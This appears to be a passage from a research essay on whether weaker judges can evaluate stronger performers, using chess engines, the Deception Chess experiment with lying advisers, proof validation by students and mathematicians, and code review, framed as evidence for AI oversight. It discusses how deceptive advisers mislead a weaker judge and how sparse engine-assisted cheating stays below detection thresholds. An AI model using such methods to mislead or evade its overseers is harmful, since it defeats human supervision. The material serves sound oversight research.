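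Many readers objected that Crafty was too weak to judge such players. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) responded by weakening it further, repeating the analysis at every search depth from 2 to 12 plies. Deeper search makes an engine much stronger, so if the ranking depended on the engine's strength, it should have changed greatly. However, the order of eight champions was the same at almost all depths: Capablanca, Kramnik, Karpov, Kasparov, Petrosian, Botvinnik, Euwe, Steinitz. Even a search of two or three plies, extended to follow captures and other forcing moves, ranked the players fairly well.

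They also drew 100 random sets of 500 positions for each champion. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of set and depth. The evidence was weaker for players with similar scores. In a separate test, only 48 of the 91 pairs of champions differed by more than chance could readily explain.

The ranking was much more stable than the judgments of individual moves behind it. Guid gives a position from Tal's 1961 match against Botvinnik, in which Tal moved a knight and later won. Crafty chose a different move at every depth from 2 to 11 plies, but chose Tal's at 12, so someone checking Tal's moves with an 11-ply search would have objected to a move that a search one ply deeper supported.

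Comparing Crafty's results at different search depths cannot reveal a bias that it has at every depth. Guid and Bratko's 2011 study, *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, was a better test because it used other engines. They first applied three stronger engines, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, to a sample of positions. At every depth, all three ranked Capablanca ahead of the average champion, Euwe behind it and Steinitz last. When they repeated the full analysis with Rybka 3, the ranking was much the same as Crafty's, except that Kasparov overtook Karpov and Fischer did significantly better. The choice of engine therefore mattered for some of the champions, and Fischer's supporters had some reason to complain about Crafty.

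### Why a weak judge can rank stronger players

Guid and Bratko also answered their critics with a small calculation. They assumed that each position has one best move and n inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p, and the judge finds it with probability pc. The judge credits the player whenever both choose the same move.

This can happen in two ways. Both may choose the best move, which has probability p·pc if their errors are independent. Or both may choose the same inferior move. The player errs with probability 1 − p and the judge with probability 1 − pc, and if each is equally likely to choose any of the n inferior moves, their errors coincide one time in n. The share of moves for which the player gets credit is therefore

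p′ = p·pc + (1 − p)(1 − pc)/n

In their example, there are ten inferior moves, and the judge finds the best move 70% of the time. Three players find it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The rate at which the first player and the judge choose the same move, p′, is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3/10 = 0.633. For the other two players, it is 0.566 and 0.499. The judge underestimates all three players but ranks them correctly, and he does not favour the third, who is as strong as he is.

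The order holds for any judge who is better than random. When p rises by one percentage point, p′ rises by pc − (1 − pc)/n points, which is positive if pc is greater than 1/(n + 1). That is the probability of finding the best move by picking blindly among the n + 1 moves. With ten inferior moves, the judge needs to be right only a little more than 9% of the time.

A weak judge needs to see more moves. In the example, a true gap of 10 points between the two best players appears to the judge as 6.7. After seeing 100 moves by each player, the judge would rank them in the wrong order about one time in six. With 1,000 moves each, this would happen about one time in a thousand. A perfect judge would be as reliable with a quarter as many moves, while a judge who was right 20% of the time would need about 80 times as many as the perfect one.

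The calculation also assumes that errors spread evenly over many inferior moves, but real positions often contain one tempting mistake. If the player and the judge both choose that move whenever they err, n is effectively 1, and the judge must be right more than half the time to rank players correctly. A judge who was right 40% of the time would credit the three players with 42%, 44% and 46% of their moves, the reverse of the correct order.

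### The same judge with a veto

If the judge who is right 70% of the time has to approve each move and objects whenever he would have played something else, he objects to 36.7% of the best player's moves. That player chooses the best move 90% of the time, and the judge wrongly rejects 30% of those moves, which is 27% of all the player's moves. So about 74% of the judge's objections (27/36.7) are wrong.

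| Player finds the best move | Judge gives credit | Judge objects | Share of objections that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 63.3% | 36.7% | 74% |
| 80% | 56.6% | 43.4% | 55% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 42% |

The judge's false alarm rate is 30% for all three players, but the strongest makes the fewest mistakes to object to.

If he also replaced every move he rejected with his own choice, the result would be worse than the table suggests. He approves a move only when it is his favourite, so the move played would always be his. All three players would then play the best move 70% of the time, which is 20 percentage points less often than the strongest player does without supervision.

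The weaker player's objections could still be useful as a reason to look again. He catches an inferior move unless he would have played it himself, so he catches 97% of them. If the best player re-examined the 36.7% of her moves that he rejects, she would look again at nearly all her mistakes, and she could keep any move she still believed in. But this too depends on how the errors are spread. If each position has only one tempting mistake, he catches only 70% of her inferior moves.

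A strict veto would be unworkable, because a supervisor who insisted on Crafty's first choice would have rejected about half of the moves by which the champions won and defended world titles. In Guid's figures, Kramnik played Crafty's first choice 59% of the time, more than any other champion, and Petrosian only 48%. Most of the rejected moves were nearly as good by Crafty's own evaluation, so a sensible supervisor would object only to moves that lost a lot by that measure. With a threshold of about one pawn, the supervisor would have objected to 1.3% of Capablanca's moves and 5.6% of Steinitz's. That is a reasonable number of objections, but the figures don't show how many were deserved.

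### Moves that the judge does not understand

Søren Riis, a computer scientist and former competitive player, thought the whole method was unsound. In *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006), he argued that it measured which champion played most like a restricted version of Crafty. Crafty itself would top the list by definition, and stronger engines would tend to rank below weaker ones because they play less like Crafty.

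He gave two examples. Against Nigel Short in Zurich in 2001, Kasparov moved his bishop to h6, a crushing move and perhaps the only one that won. At 12 plies, Crafty penalised it by more than two pawns and did not rank it among its twenty best moves. Against Bent Larsen in Portorož, Fischer captured on h5 with his rook, the only move that clearly won. Crafty penalised that by 0.41 pawns. A supervisor who objected only to losses of a pawn or more would have stopped Kasparov's move but allowed Fischer's.

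In terms of the formula, Riis's objection is that the errors are not independent. The clearest example is a copy of the judge, which finds the best move 70% of the time but gets credit for 100% of its moves because it makes all the same mistakes. With human players, the more likely problem is that the judge is stricter with some than with others. If he recognised only 62% of the best player's good moves instead of 70%, because more of them are too difficult for him, she would get credit for 56.2% of her moves and drop below the second player, who has 56.6%.

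Guid and Bratko gave the formula and its example in reply to other readers who had made similar complaints. The formula shows that the judge need not be stronger than the players, but it assumes the independence that Riis disputes. Guid and Bratko acknowledged that their method relied on further, subtler assumptions and that a stronger engine would be preferable.

The two brilliant moves are conclusive evidence against using Crafty to approve single moves by Kasparov or Fischer, but much weaker evidence against the ranking. Neither game was in the data, because neither was from a world championship match. Capablanca's lead over Kasparov was 0.0285 pawns per move. Unfair penalties of two pawns would have to occur about 14 times in every 1,000 moves to produce that gap, and moves like the one against Short are surely rarer than that. A small bias against a whole style of play could produce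 the same gap and be harder to notice, and Fischer's improvement under Rybka 3 suggests that Crafty had some bias of this kind.

Later researchers have been divided. An early draft of *Chess Performance Benchmarking* said Crafty's ability to rank players stronger than itself was counterintuitive and needed justification. Haworth and colleagues later found support for this ability in data from Stockfish, a stronger engine, and concluded that Crafty's shallow analysis was enough to rank the champions accurately, though not to rate them. They also warned that engines tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between Crafty and Rybka is less reassuring than it looks. Riis had a more basic doubt about all engines, because in a drawn position the best practical move depends on which mistakes the opponent is likely to make.

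Human experts can misjudge a deep move just as Crafty did. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever have played so early. One commentator on the English-language broadcast thought it was a mistake, and the professional beside him could not tell whether it was good. AlphaGo won, and professionals who studied the move came to admire it. The story is a good warning against vetoing a move quickly, but it is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, because people are more likely to remember strange moves that turned out well than those that experts rightly called bad.

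### From the quality of moves to a rating

If average move quality measures skill, it should agree with ratings, which depend only on results. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, tested this on over 6,000 games. They chose games in which both players' ratings were close to the same round number, such as 2400 or 2500, and analysed them with Rybka 3 to a depth of 13 plies. They estimated the engine's rating at that depth at 2650 to 2700, so it was no stronger than the best players in the sample.

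Unlike Guid and Bratko, they had the engine evaluate nearly all the reasonable moves in each position. Choosing the best move shows little skill if every other move loses at once, and more if several alternatives look attractive. They also gave errors less weight when one side was already well ahead or behind, so an error that took a player from equality to a one-pawn disadvantage counted for more than one that reduced an advantage from three pawns to two.

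Their model gives the probability that a player will choose each move. If the best move has probability p₀, a move with a weighted loss of δ has probability p₀ raised to the power 1/y, where y = e^(−(δ/s)^c). Both s and c are fitted to the games. The number s measures how well the player notices small differences between moves, and a player with a lower s is less likely to choose a slightly inferior move. The number c measures how consistently he avoids bad moves.

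Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, used this model to predict the average error of players at each level on one fixed set of positions. The error falls steadily as the rating rises:

| Rating | 2200 | 2300 | 2400 | 2500 | 2600 | 2700 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average weighted error (pawns) | 0.088 | 0.084 | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

A straight line through these figures converts any average error into an "intrinsic" rating equal to 3571 minus 15,413 times the error. This supports ranking by moves better than the agreement between engines does, because game results check the engine's verdicts independently. However, they check only averages over thousands of moves, and the top players on the scale are about as strong as the engine judging them, rather than far stronger.

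A grandmaster rated 2700 would beat a master rated 2200 nearly every time, yet their average errors per move differ by only three hundredths of a pawn. Suppose an equal position offers just two sensible moves, one of them a tenth of a pawn better. With Regan's fitted values, a player rated 2700 would choose the better move about 68% of the time and a player rated 2100 about 64%, so one such choice is almost no evidence of who made it.

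Regan points out that a professional's 50 games in a year are a small sample of results but contain about 1,500 significant decisions. Even several hundred moves can leave a player's estimated rating very uncertain. Fischer's 680 analysed moves in the 1972 world championship match give an estimate of 2650, with a 95% range from 2434 to 2867. That range extends from well below an ordinary grandmaster's rating to above that of any champion of Fischer's time.

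### A few moves can decide a game

Averages can also hide the moves that matter most. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, simulated a cheat who gets help from a strong engine only a few times per game. Both players were copies of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500. Stockfish at full strength, rated 3190, could choose a limited number of White's moves, and after each one the weak player had to continue alone. Keren averaged the results over a million games for each arrangement, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half.

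Without help, White scored about 0.51. Three engine moves at random points raised this only to 0.553. When the helper waited for positions in which its move would gain substantially more than the weak player's, three moves raised the score to 0.838, and even one move helped more than five random ones. These are average scores that include draws, so 0.838 is not a win rate.

With three moves available, the helper estimated White's expected score after its own move and after the weak player's likely moves, and stepped in if the difference exceeded a threshold. The best thresholds were 0.133 for the first intervention, 0.147 for the second and 0.193 for the third, so the helper became more selective as it had fewer moves left. A more elaborate rule compared the gain from stepping in now with the expected gain from waiting. It reached 0.705 with one move and 0.822 with two.

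Such a cheat would be hard to catch with ranking methods. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) describes Regan's system, which the international chess federation uses to detect cheating. It predicts how many of a player's moves should match the engine's first choice and measures how far the actual number exceeds that. It flags a player when the excess reaches about four standard deviations. Suppose an honest player has an even chance of matching the engine on each of 30 moves in a game. The standard deviation is then 2.7 matches, so turning three misses into matches adds only 1.1 standard deviations. At that rate, the cheat would need about 14 games on average to reach the threshold, although his results would have changed from the first game.

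The simulation is encouraging for supervisors because most of the benefit came from correcting a few moves. But the helper was vastly stronger than the player, and it had to recognise both the critical moment and the right move. A judge weaker than the performer may be unable to do either, and Keren did not test such a judge.

The benefit also depended on who finished the game. Keren compared the engine, weakened to a rating of 1500, with people of about the same rating on the site Lichess. From positions at move 30 in which White's expected score was 0.75, the engine scored 0.81 and the people 0.64. Keren therefore treats the simulated scores as an upper bound for human cheats and suggests subtracting about 0.08.

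## Experiments with judges of different skill in chess and mathematics

The chess engine Crafty could rank champions who played better than it did, but we can infer little from this about how people judge, or how much their judgment improves with playing skill. The direct test is to show the same material to judges of different strengths. Psychologists have done this with chess positions, and education researchers with proofs. A few amateurs have run experiments closer to AI oversight, in which a weak player chooses among moves from stronger advisers, some of whom lie.

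### Rating chess positions

In 1979 Dennis Holding asked players rated roughly 1000 to 2000 to say who stood better in chess positions, allowing three minutes for each. The stronger players gave more correct evaluations. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, wanted to test stronger players and give them less time to calculate. They recruited 63 people, from candidate masters to the world elite. Eight were rated above 2700, a level only 39 players in the world had reached at the time.

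Each participant saw 56 positions from professional games for 5 seconds each. They then rated each position on a seven-point scale from a decisive advantage for White, through equality, to a decisive advantage for Black. A participant's error was the number of points between their rating and that of the chess engine Fritz 12.

| Group | Players | Average rating | Average error (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
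| Candidate masters | 14 | 2106 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 15 | 2314 | 1.52 |
| International players | 17 | 2486 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 17 | 2691 | 1.17 |

Differences in rating accounted for 44% of the variance in the players' errors, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. If ratings and errors both follow bell curves, the stronger of two randomly chosen players would be the more accurate judge about 73% of the time. Better players therefore tend to be better judges, with many exceptions. The stronger players did not take longer to answer.

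The players' absolute accuracy was less impressive. Each of the seven verdicts was correct for eight positions, so someone who answered "equal" every time would have been off by 1.71 steps on average. The average error was only 8% lower than that for the candidate masters, who would beat almost anyone at an ordinary chess club, and 32% lower for the world-class players. The players probably expected more balanced positions than they got, since they did worst when one side was far ahead, where a cautious answer produces the largest error. They also did worse on crowded boards, with an average error of 1.50 steps when there were about 25 pieces and 1.31 when there were about 16.

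The 44% is higher than the figures from two studies, cited by Chassy and colleagues, in which players had to find a move. In those studies, the quality of the chosen move accounted for 15% and 29% of the variance in skill. It would be odd if judging followed skill more closely than finding a move does. A likelier explanation for the gap is that the evaluation test used more positions, which makes each player's score more reliable.

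Neither Holding nor Chassy and colleagues tested judgments of moves. A move that loses half a pawn may not change which of the seven categories the position belongs in, so a player with a perfect score on this test might still miss most ordinary mistakes. The test could also underrate a player's ability to judge moves. If he always overrates attacking positions, he makes the same error before and after a move, and the error cancels when he compares the two positions. Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether a stronger player's odd-looking move was a blunder or part of a plan.

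In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) collected 820 moves that users of the chess site Lichess had marked "!!" when annotating games, and trained a neural network to tell them from other moves. The network was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among moves that a strong engine evaluated equally, it was slightly more likely to predict "!!" for those that a second engine, which imitates human players rated about 1900, evaluated lower. So Lichess users seem to admire moves that a good club player would tend to miss. But they may not have been able to recognise those moves unaided, because annotators can consult an engine and usually know how the game continued.

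### Advisers who may be lying

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed a test in which people would judge moves. A player would get advice from a far stronger program without knowing whether it was designed to help him win or make him lose. The chance that it was designed to make him lose would be high enough that always ignoring the advice would be better than always following it, so he could benefit from the advice only by telling good suggestions from bad ones.

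Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, ran a version with human advisers in place of the programs, which Miller and colleagues did not build. Three advisers argued in a chat room while the player, Alex, decided on each move against a chess program called Komodo 12. Zane, one of the advisers, wanted Alex to win, and the other two wanted him to lose. Zane put Alex's rating very roughly at 800 to 900, the advisers' at 1500 to 1600, and Komodo's at 1200 to 1300.

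Alex won. With those ratings, he could have expected to score about 9% on his own, counting draws as half, and one of his advisers about 85%. A win was therefore about nine times as likely if he was playing at his advisers' level as if their advice did nothing for him. That is decent evidence for one game, although the ratings are guesses and the program played badly.

In his comments in *Deception Chess*, Alex wrote that he focused on judging the moves instead of testing the advisers. The advisers suggested many moves that he recognised as good but would not have considered, and he found evaluating moves much easier than coming up with them. At the end, though, he assigned a 70% probability to one of the two liars being the honest adviser.

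That liar had given honest advice for most of the game, planning to betray Alex later, but the program collapsed before he could. His one serious attempt at sabotage failed. At move 21 Zane wanted to bring the queen to the middle of the board. The liar believed this was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex chose a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the false argument had led Alex to a good decision. At move 30 Alex rejected Zane's honest advice to push a pawn, which Zane thought would win, because the move looked suspicious. Alex won partly because the liars dared to suggest so few bad moves.

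A second game went worse. The player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He twice misunderstood the notation and ran short of time. At move 22 one liar urged him to capture a rook, while the honest adviser insisted this would be a terrible blunder. Max took the rook, lost his queen and was checkmated twelve moves later. Afterwards he said he was sure that the adviser who had urged the capture was lying, and he named the other liar with 90% confidence.

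So the player who won trusted the wrong adviser, while the player who lost identified both liars. With only two games this may be a coincidence, but it shows how ranking and approval can come apart. Max could say who was untrustworthy, and he still approved the move that cost him the game. (The blunder itself may have given the culprit away.)

Zane never organised a third game, so the sample is tiny. The two games also differed in the player's experience, not just in the result, and neither player played comparison games with no advisers or with only honest ones. Some readers saw Max's trouble with the notation as a flaw in the experiment. Others thought that a novice who depends on experts will always have such misunderstandings, and that good advisers should anticipate them.

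A more serious objection is that players can learn from hindsight, because they can stop trusting an adviser whose suggestion turns out badly. This is a legitimate way to supervise an adviser whose mistakes show up quickly and do limited damage, but it doesn't help with the first disastrous suggestion. One reader proposed asking the player to choose only once, in a position where strong players agree on the best move and weak players can't tell which it is. This would remove the hindsight and allow dozens of trials in the time one game takes.

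Another reader wanted to start with honest advisers. A player would get suggestions from two engines of different strength, without knowing which was which, and his results would be compared with those he gets using the stronger engine alone. He might side with the weaker engine because its way of choosing moves is more like his own. This experiment seems a better use of time than a third game of Deception Chess, because we need to know how well people choose between honest advisers before we can tell how much harm the lies do.

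Studies of honest advice mostly don't measure how well people judge single steps. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) gave players of the negotiation game Diplomacy suggestions from an AI system that plays it at a superhuman level. In a dozen games, the advice helped novices compete with experienced players. But since nobody was trying to mislead them, novices could have gained a lot by simply following it. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) assumes in its chess experiment that players follow every recommendation exactly, which leaves no room for judgment.

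Deception Chess does avoid one common problem with advice. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) reports that an engine's recommended line often requires a longer sequence of precise moves than most players can manage. Alex's advisers stayed until the end, so he did not have to find the follow-up moves alone.

### The public against a champion

Two public games gave weak players more advice and much more time. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played White against "the World" on a Microsoft website. Four young players each recommended a move and gave their reasons, anybody could vote, and the World played the move with the most votes. Tens of thousands of people took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but the outcome was very uncertain for most of the game.

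Credit for the World's play, which people sometimes cite as a triumph of the kind of collective judgment Aristotle had in mind, belongs largely to Irina Krush, one of the four advisers. She pooled the analysis of strong players and of people running chess programs, and the voters followed her for most of the game. Near the end, her recommendation did not appear on the site in time, the voters chose a different move, and the World soon lost.

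A vote of this kind reveals little about the typical voter. Suppose that 30% of the voters follow one adviser and the other 70% spread their votes evenly over four other moves. The adviser's move wins with 30%, against 17.5% for each of the others, even though most people voted for a different move. Her followers don't need to understand the move, as long as they have noticed that she is usually right. They are ranking advisers, which is easier than judging moves. This made the World play much better than its average member would have.

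In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, played a game against more than 100,000 members of the public on Chess.com. They played freestyle chess, which shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns so that memorised openings are of little use. The public had a day for each move, and after 32 moves they forced a draw by repeatedly checking Carlsen's king.

Voters were not supposed to use engines, but by 2025 anybody could run a free program far stronger than Carlsen. A small group of cheats could have had a large influence because they would all have voted for the same move. If the honest voters split evenly between two moves, even 5% who secretly consult an engine will decide the vote. The team could also have drawn without cheating, since good players could persuade others in the discussions, and a team that avoids risks can sometimes hold a much stronger opponent.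 We can't tell from the result which of these things happened.

The two games also differed in their rules, openings and the strength of the available engines, so the improvement from a loss to a draw is not a sign that the public became better at judging moves. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to know each voter's rating and how they would have voted before seeing any advice.

### Students judging proofs

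The correctness of a proof step doesn't depend on later steps, so a judge doesn't have to predict what the performer will do next. One might expect this to make judging proofs less dependent on skill.

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates who were taking a first course in writing proofs. The students first tried to prove that, for any positive whole number n, if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Two succeeded. All eight then read four short arguments by earlier students, only one of which was a proof, and said whether each was a proof. The interviewer, who also taught the course, asked questions and encouraged the students to keep thinking, but never told them whether an argument was correct.

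At first only 46% of the 32 judgments were correct, and by the end 81% were. Splitting these figures by type of argument makes them more informative:

| | First judgment | Final judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed arguments rejected | 10 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Flawed arguments accepted | 8 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Unsure about a flawed argument | 6 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Valid proof accepted | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
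| Unsure about the valid proof | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The hit rate rose from 42% to 75%. One student temporarily rejected the valid proof between these two judgments, but all eight accepted it in the end. Selden and Selden think that on a test, without prompting, the students would probably have done about as well as if they had guessed. This seems a little harsh, because students who guessed would have rejected the valid proof about as often as the flawed ones, and nobody rejected it at first. Still, a hit rate of 42% on first reading would be far too low for anyone who has to approve proofs.

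The final figures are also evidence that people can judge arguments for a theorem they cannot prove. Even if the two students who had proved the theorem judged all four arguments correctly, the other six, who could not prove it, rejected the flawed arguments in at least 12 of 18 judgments, and all six accepted the valid proof. That is a hit rate of at least 67% with no false alarms. They had expert prompting, though, and judged only four arguments, so there is little reason to expect the same rates elsewhere.

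The students were better at noticing small errors than at noticing that an argument proved the wrong thing. One argument was meant to prove that n is a multiple of 3 if n² is. It started from the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3, but its next step was n = 3m, which assumes the conclusion. The algebra that followed was correct, but it showed only that n² is a multiple of 3 if n is. At first two students rejected this argument and four accepted it, and one said she could "see it better than the rest". By the end seven of the eight had rejected it.

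Another argument went from n² = 3x to nn = 3x, and from there to the claim that 3 divides n. The last claim is true because the theorem is true, but the argument gives no reason why it follows. Selden and Selden point out that filling this gap would amount to proving the theorem. A judge would therefore have to complete the task himself to confirm that the step is valid, but he only needs to see that a reason is missing to object to it. Six of the eight students eventually saw that it was missing.

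### Where mathematicians disagree

Selden and Selden assumed that mathematicians nearly always agree about whether a proof is valid, but they did not test any mathematicians. In 2012, Inglis and Alcock gave Selden and Selden's four arguments and two new ones to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians, and recorded their eye movements (*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*).

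Three of the six arguments had clear mistakes. The mathematicians reliably rejected these, while the undergraduates rejected them significantly less often. On the other three, the two groups did not differ significantly, and the mathematicians disagreed widely among themselves. Six of them accepted an argument involving the number e, and six rejected it. The other two disputed arguments came from Selden and Selden's set, and one of those must be the argument they had classed as the valid proof.

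The mathematicians split evenly on whether the argument involving e was valid, perhaps because they applied different standards. One said she could not tell what needed proof without knowing how the author had defined the exponential function and the logarithm, though she would bet the argument worked. Another thought it was probably valid but worried about how many assumptions it left unstated. Inglis and Alcock therefore declined to report how many answers were "correct", so their experiment gives no accuracy figures to compare with the 46% and 81%.

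Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, had already found disagreement among eight mathematicians, though less of it. All eight agreed about two of Selden and Selden's four arguments, while one dissented on the third and two on the fourth. They sometimes checked a step by trying a few examples or finding an informal reason to believe it, rather than by deducing it. This is sensible for an experienced reader who knows which examples are likely to expose an error, but a novice who copied it might accept a false step because it worked for the numbers they tried.

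The two groups took about equally long to read the arguments, but their eye movements differed. The students spent 55% of that time looking at formulas, against 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also moved back and forth more between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock interpret these movements as an effort to work out why each line follows from the one before. Written proofs often leave that reason to the reader, so a judge has to notice that one is needed, guess which one the author had in mind, and decide whether it is good enough.

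Judges may also be wrong about how they judge. Some of Weber's mathematicians said that they first skim a proof to get the overall structure and then go back for the details. The mathematicians in the eye-tracking experiment did not do this. On average half of their reading time had passed before they first looked at the last line. (The arguments were short, so they may behave differently with a research paper.)

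Language models show a similar gap between judging and doing. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), researchers planted errors in two polished proofs about partial differential equations and asked two AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to find them. The models recognised invalid steps, even though formal proofs of the same theorems worked only by assuming much of the underlying theory. But both test proofs were flawed, so a model that rejected everything would have got both verdicts right. Locating the errors is better evidence, though it doesn't show how often the models raise false alarms.

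### Does it help that each line can be checked?

Nobody has measured judging and doing on a common scale in both chess and mathematics, so any comparison is rough. First-year students rejected the clearly flawed proofs less often than researchers did, although the mathematics was elementary and they had unlimited time, so skill mattered even when correctness was local.

A weaker judge seems able to gain more from a hint in mathematics than in chess. One student in Selden and Selden's study at first accepted the argument that began with n = 3m as a proof. The interviewer kept asking her about it, and after half a minute of silence she changed her mind. When the interviewer asked where the m had come from, she went back to the start and saw that the argument began in the wrong place. She could confirm this without relying on the interviewer's word.

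In chess, a hint works well when its consequences are immediate, as with a queen that the opponent can take, but badly when they are ten moves away. Max's advisers could hardly discuss anything beyond the next move or two with him, so they argued about general strategy instead. This made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions, because the dishonest ones could appeal to general principles too.

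Being able to check each step separately probably does most to weaken the link between judging and doing when someone stronger points out the suspicious step. It would help much less if the stronger party couldn't find the flaw either, as with the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described, or if experts disagreed about what counts as a flaw. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking people to prove some theorems and then judge arguments for those theorems, once unaided and once with a single line marked as doubtful. Some of the marked lines would have to be correct, because otherwise the judges could score well by rejecting every marked line.

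## Code review: planted defects and review records

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change to a program before the team accepts it. As with the student proofs, researchers can give reviewers code with known errors and count how many the reviewers find. Researchers can also study the comments that working teams have left in past reviews, which are plentiful but harder to interpret.

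### What a reviewer sees

A change (also called a patch or a pull request) consists of the lines the author wants to add, remove or alter, usually with a short description. The reviewer compares the old and new versions of those lines and either approves the change or asks for corrections. The rest of the program may fill thousands of files, which the reviewer sees only by opening them.

Reviewers often know whether the change passed its tests. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so a pass gives little evidence about untested inputs. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, and such a test can fail a different solution that works just as well.

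Some defects, such as a division by a number that could be zero, are visible in the changed lines. Others are visible only to someone who knows how the rest of the program uses those lines. Still others depend on knowledge that appears nowhere in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment with five functions that broke conventions not stated in the code, for example by always dividing a yearly insurance premium by 365 when the convention is to count the actual days. AI reviewers caught some of these bugs every time and others never. In all five reviews of a function that estimates interest rates, they complained about the sorting of the data, missed the wrong formula and declared the code correct.

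### A change that is correct line by line

Suppose a shop's program has a function that looks up how many units of a product are in stock, and returns −1 if the shop no longer sells the product. A developer notices that the website sometimes displays "−1 available", and changes one line:

```python
# stock.py
def units_in_stock(code):
    if code not in catalogue:
        return 0          # previously: return -1
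    return catalogue[code].units
```

A reviewer who reads this has no reason to object. The shop has no units to sell of a product it has dropped, the website now displays a sensible number, and the tests pass. But another file, which is not part of the change, orders new stock every night:

```python
# reorder.py
for code in all_codes_ever_sold:
    units = units_in_stock(code)
    if units == -1:
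        continue          # discontinued, so do not order
    if units < 10:
        order(code, 50)
```

This code uses −1 to recognise discontinued products. After the change it gets 0 for them, so it orders 50 units of each. If the shop has discontinued 200 products, the code will order 10,000 unwanted units on the first night.

Petrosian's quiet pawn move was hard to judge because its value depended on how the game would continue. The reviewer here doesn't need to predict anything, because `reorder.py` already exists. The change is wrong given what the team had already written, but he misses this because he is looking at only one file, whereas a chess player can see the whole board.

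He could find the problem by searching for every place that uses `units_in_stock`, which takes more patience than skill. The search would fail if the two files were connected in some other way, for example if one wrote the number to a database and the other read it from there. Tests might also miss the problem, because programmers often test a file like `reorder.py` with a stand-in for the stock function, and if the stand-in still returns −1, the test will pass.

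*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on changes written by AI agents in 2,034 software projects. Only 6.5% of the comments named an existing part of the program outside the change. Reviewers probably look beyond the change more often than that, but it is hard to tell how often, because the automatic method missed many references and a reviewer can check other files without mentioning them. Comments that named something outside the change were somewhat more common in larger projects. Their odds were 1.35 times as high when a project had ten times as many code files.

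### Planted vulnerabilities

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues planted defects that reviewers could find without looking at any other file. They asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of code that managed employees' holidays. The participants did not know the study was about security.

Each participant received one of two versions. One pasted text from the user straight into a database command. This allows "SQL injection", in which an attacker types text that changes what the command does. The other accepted any whole number as an amount, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one. Neither version properly checked what the user had typed.

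After the first review, Braz and colleagues told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

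In the first review, reviewers noticed the SQL injection vulnerability about three times as often as the unchecked amount. Braz and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, because SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognisable pattern. To notice the unchecked amount, reviewers had to think of the attack themselves. That is part of the attacker's work, so judging lost much of its advantage over doing.

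The warning helped 20 of the 80 people who had missed the defect. Many who then found the SQL injection said they had needed a reminder to think about security, so they already had the knowledge but had been looking for other things. Most of those who had missed the unchecked amount still couldn't find it. Some had noticed an ordinary logic error, which the experimenters had planted as an attention check, and assumed it was the vulnerability.

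This is a weaker hint than marking a single line as doubtful, and the experiment probably overstates its effect. Everyone who got the warning also read the code a second time, so some of the 20 might have found the defect without the warning. The warning was always true, so the experiment doesn't measure a false alarm rate.

Years of professional experience did not significantly predict who would find the defect in the first review, but reviewing code often and thinking about vulnerabilities when writing one's own code did. In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Braz and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that manual review is not very effective against such defects.

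This can be reconciled with the chess experiments, where stronger players were clearly better judges, because years of experience don't measure results the way a chess rating does. A programmer can work for ten years without ever having to think like an attacker. The code review experiments therefore give a reason not to choose reviewers by seniority, but little reason to believe that skill is irrelevant.

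Among the 30 developers, those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of their apparent skill at finding defects may therefore be a willingness to report doubtful ones.

### What the records of working teams contain

Reviewers in an experiment may try harder than usual, or less hard because nothing depends on the result. Records of ordinary work avoid this problem. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from review with the comments they wrote. Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 employees, surveyed 873 programmers and testers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

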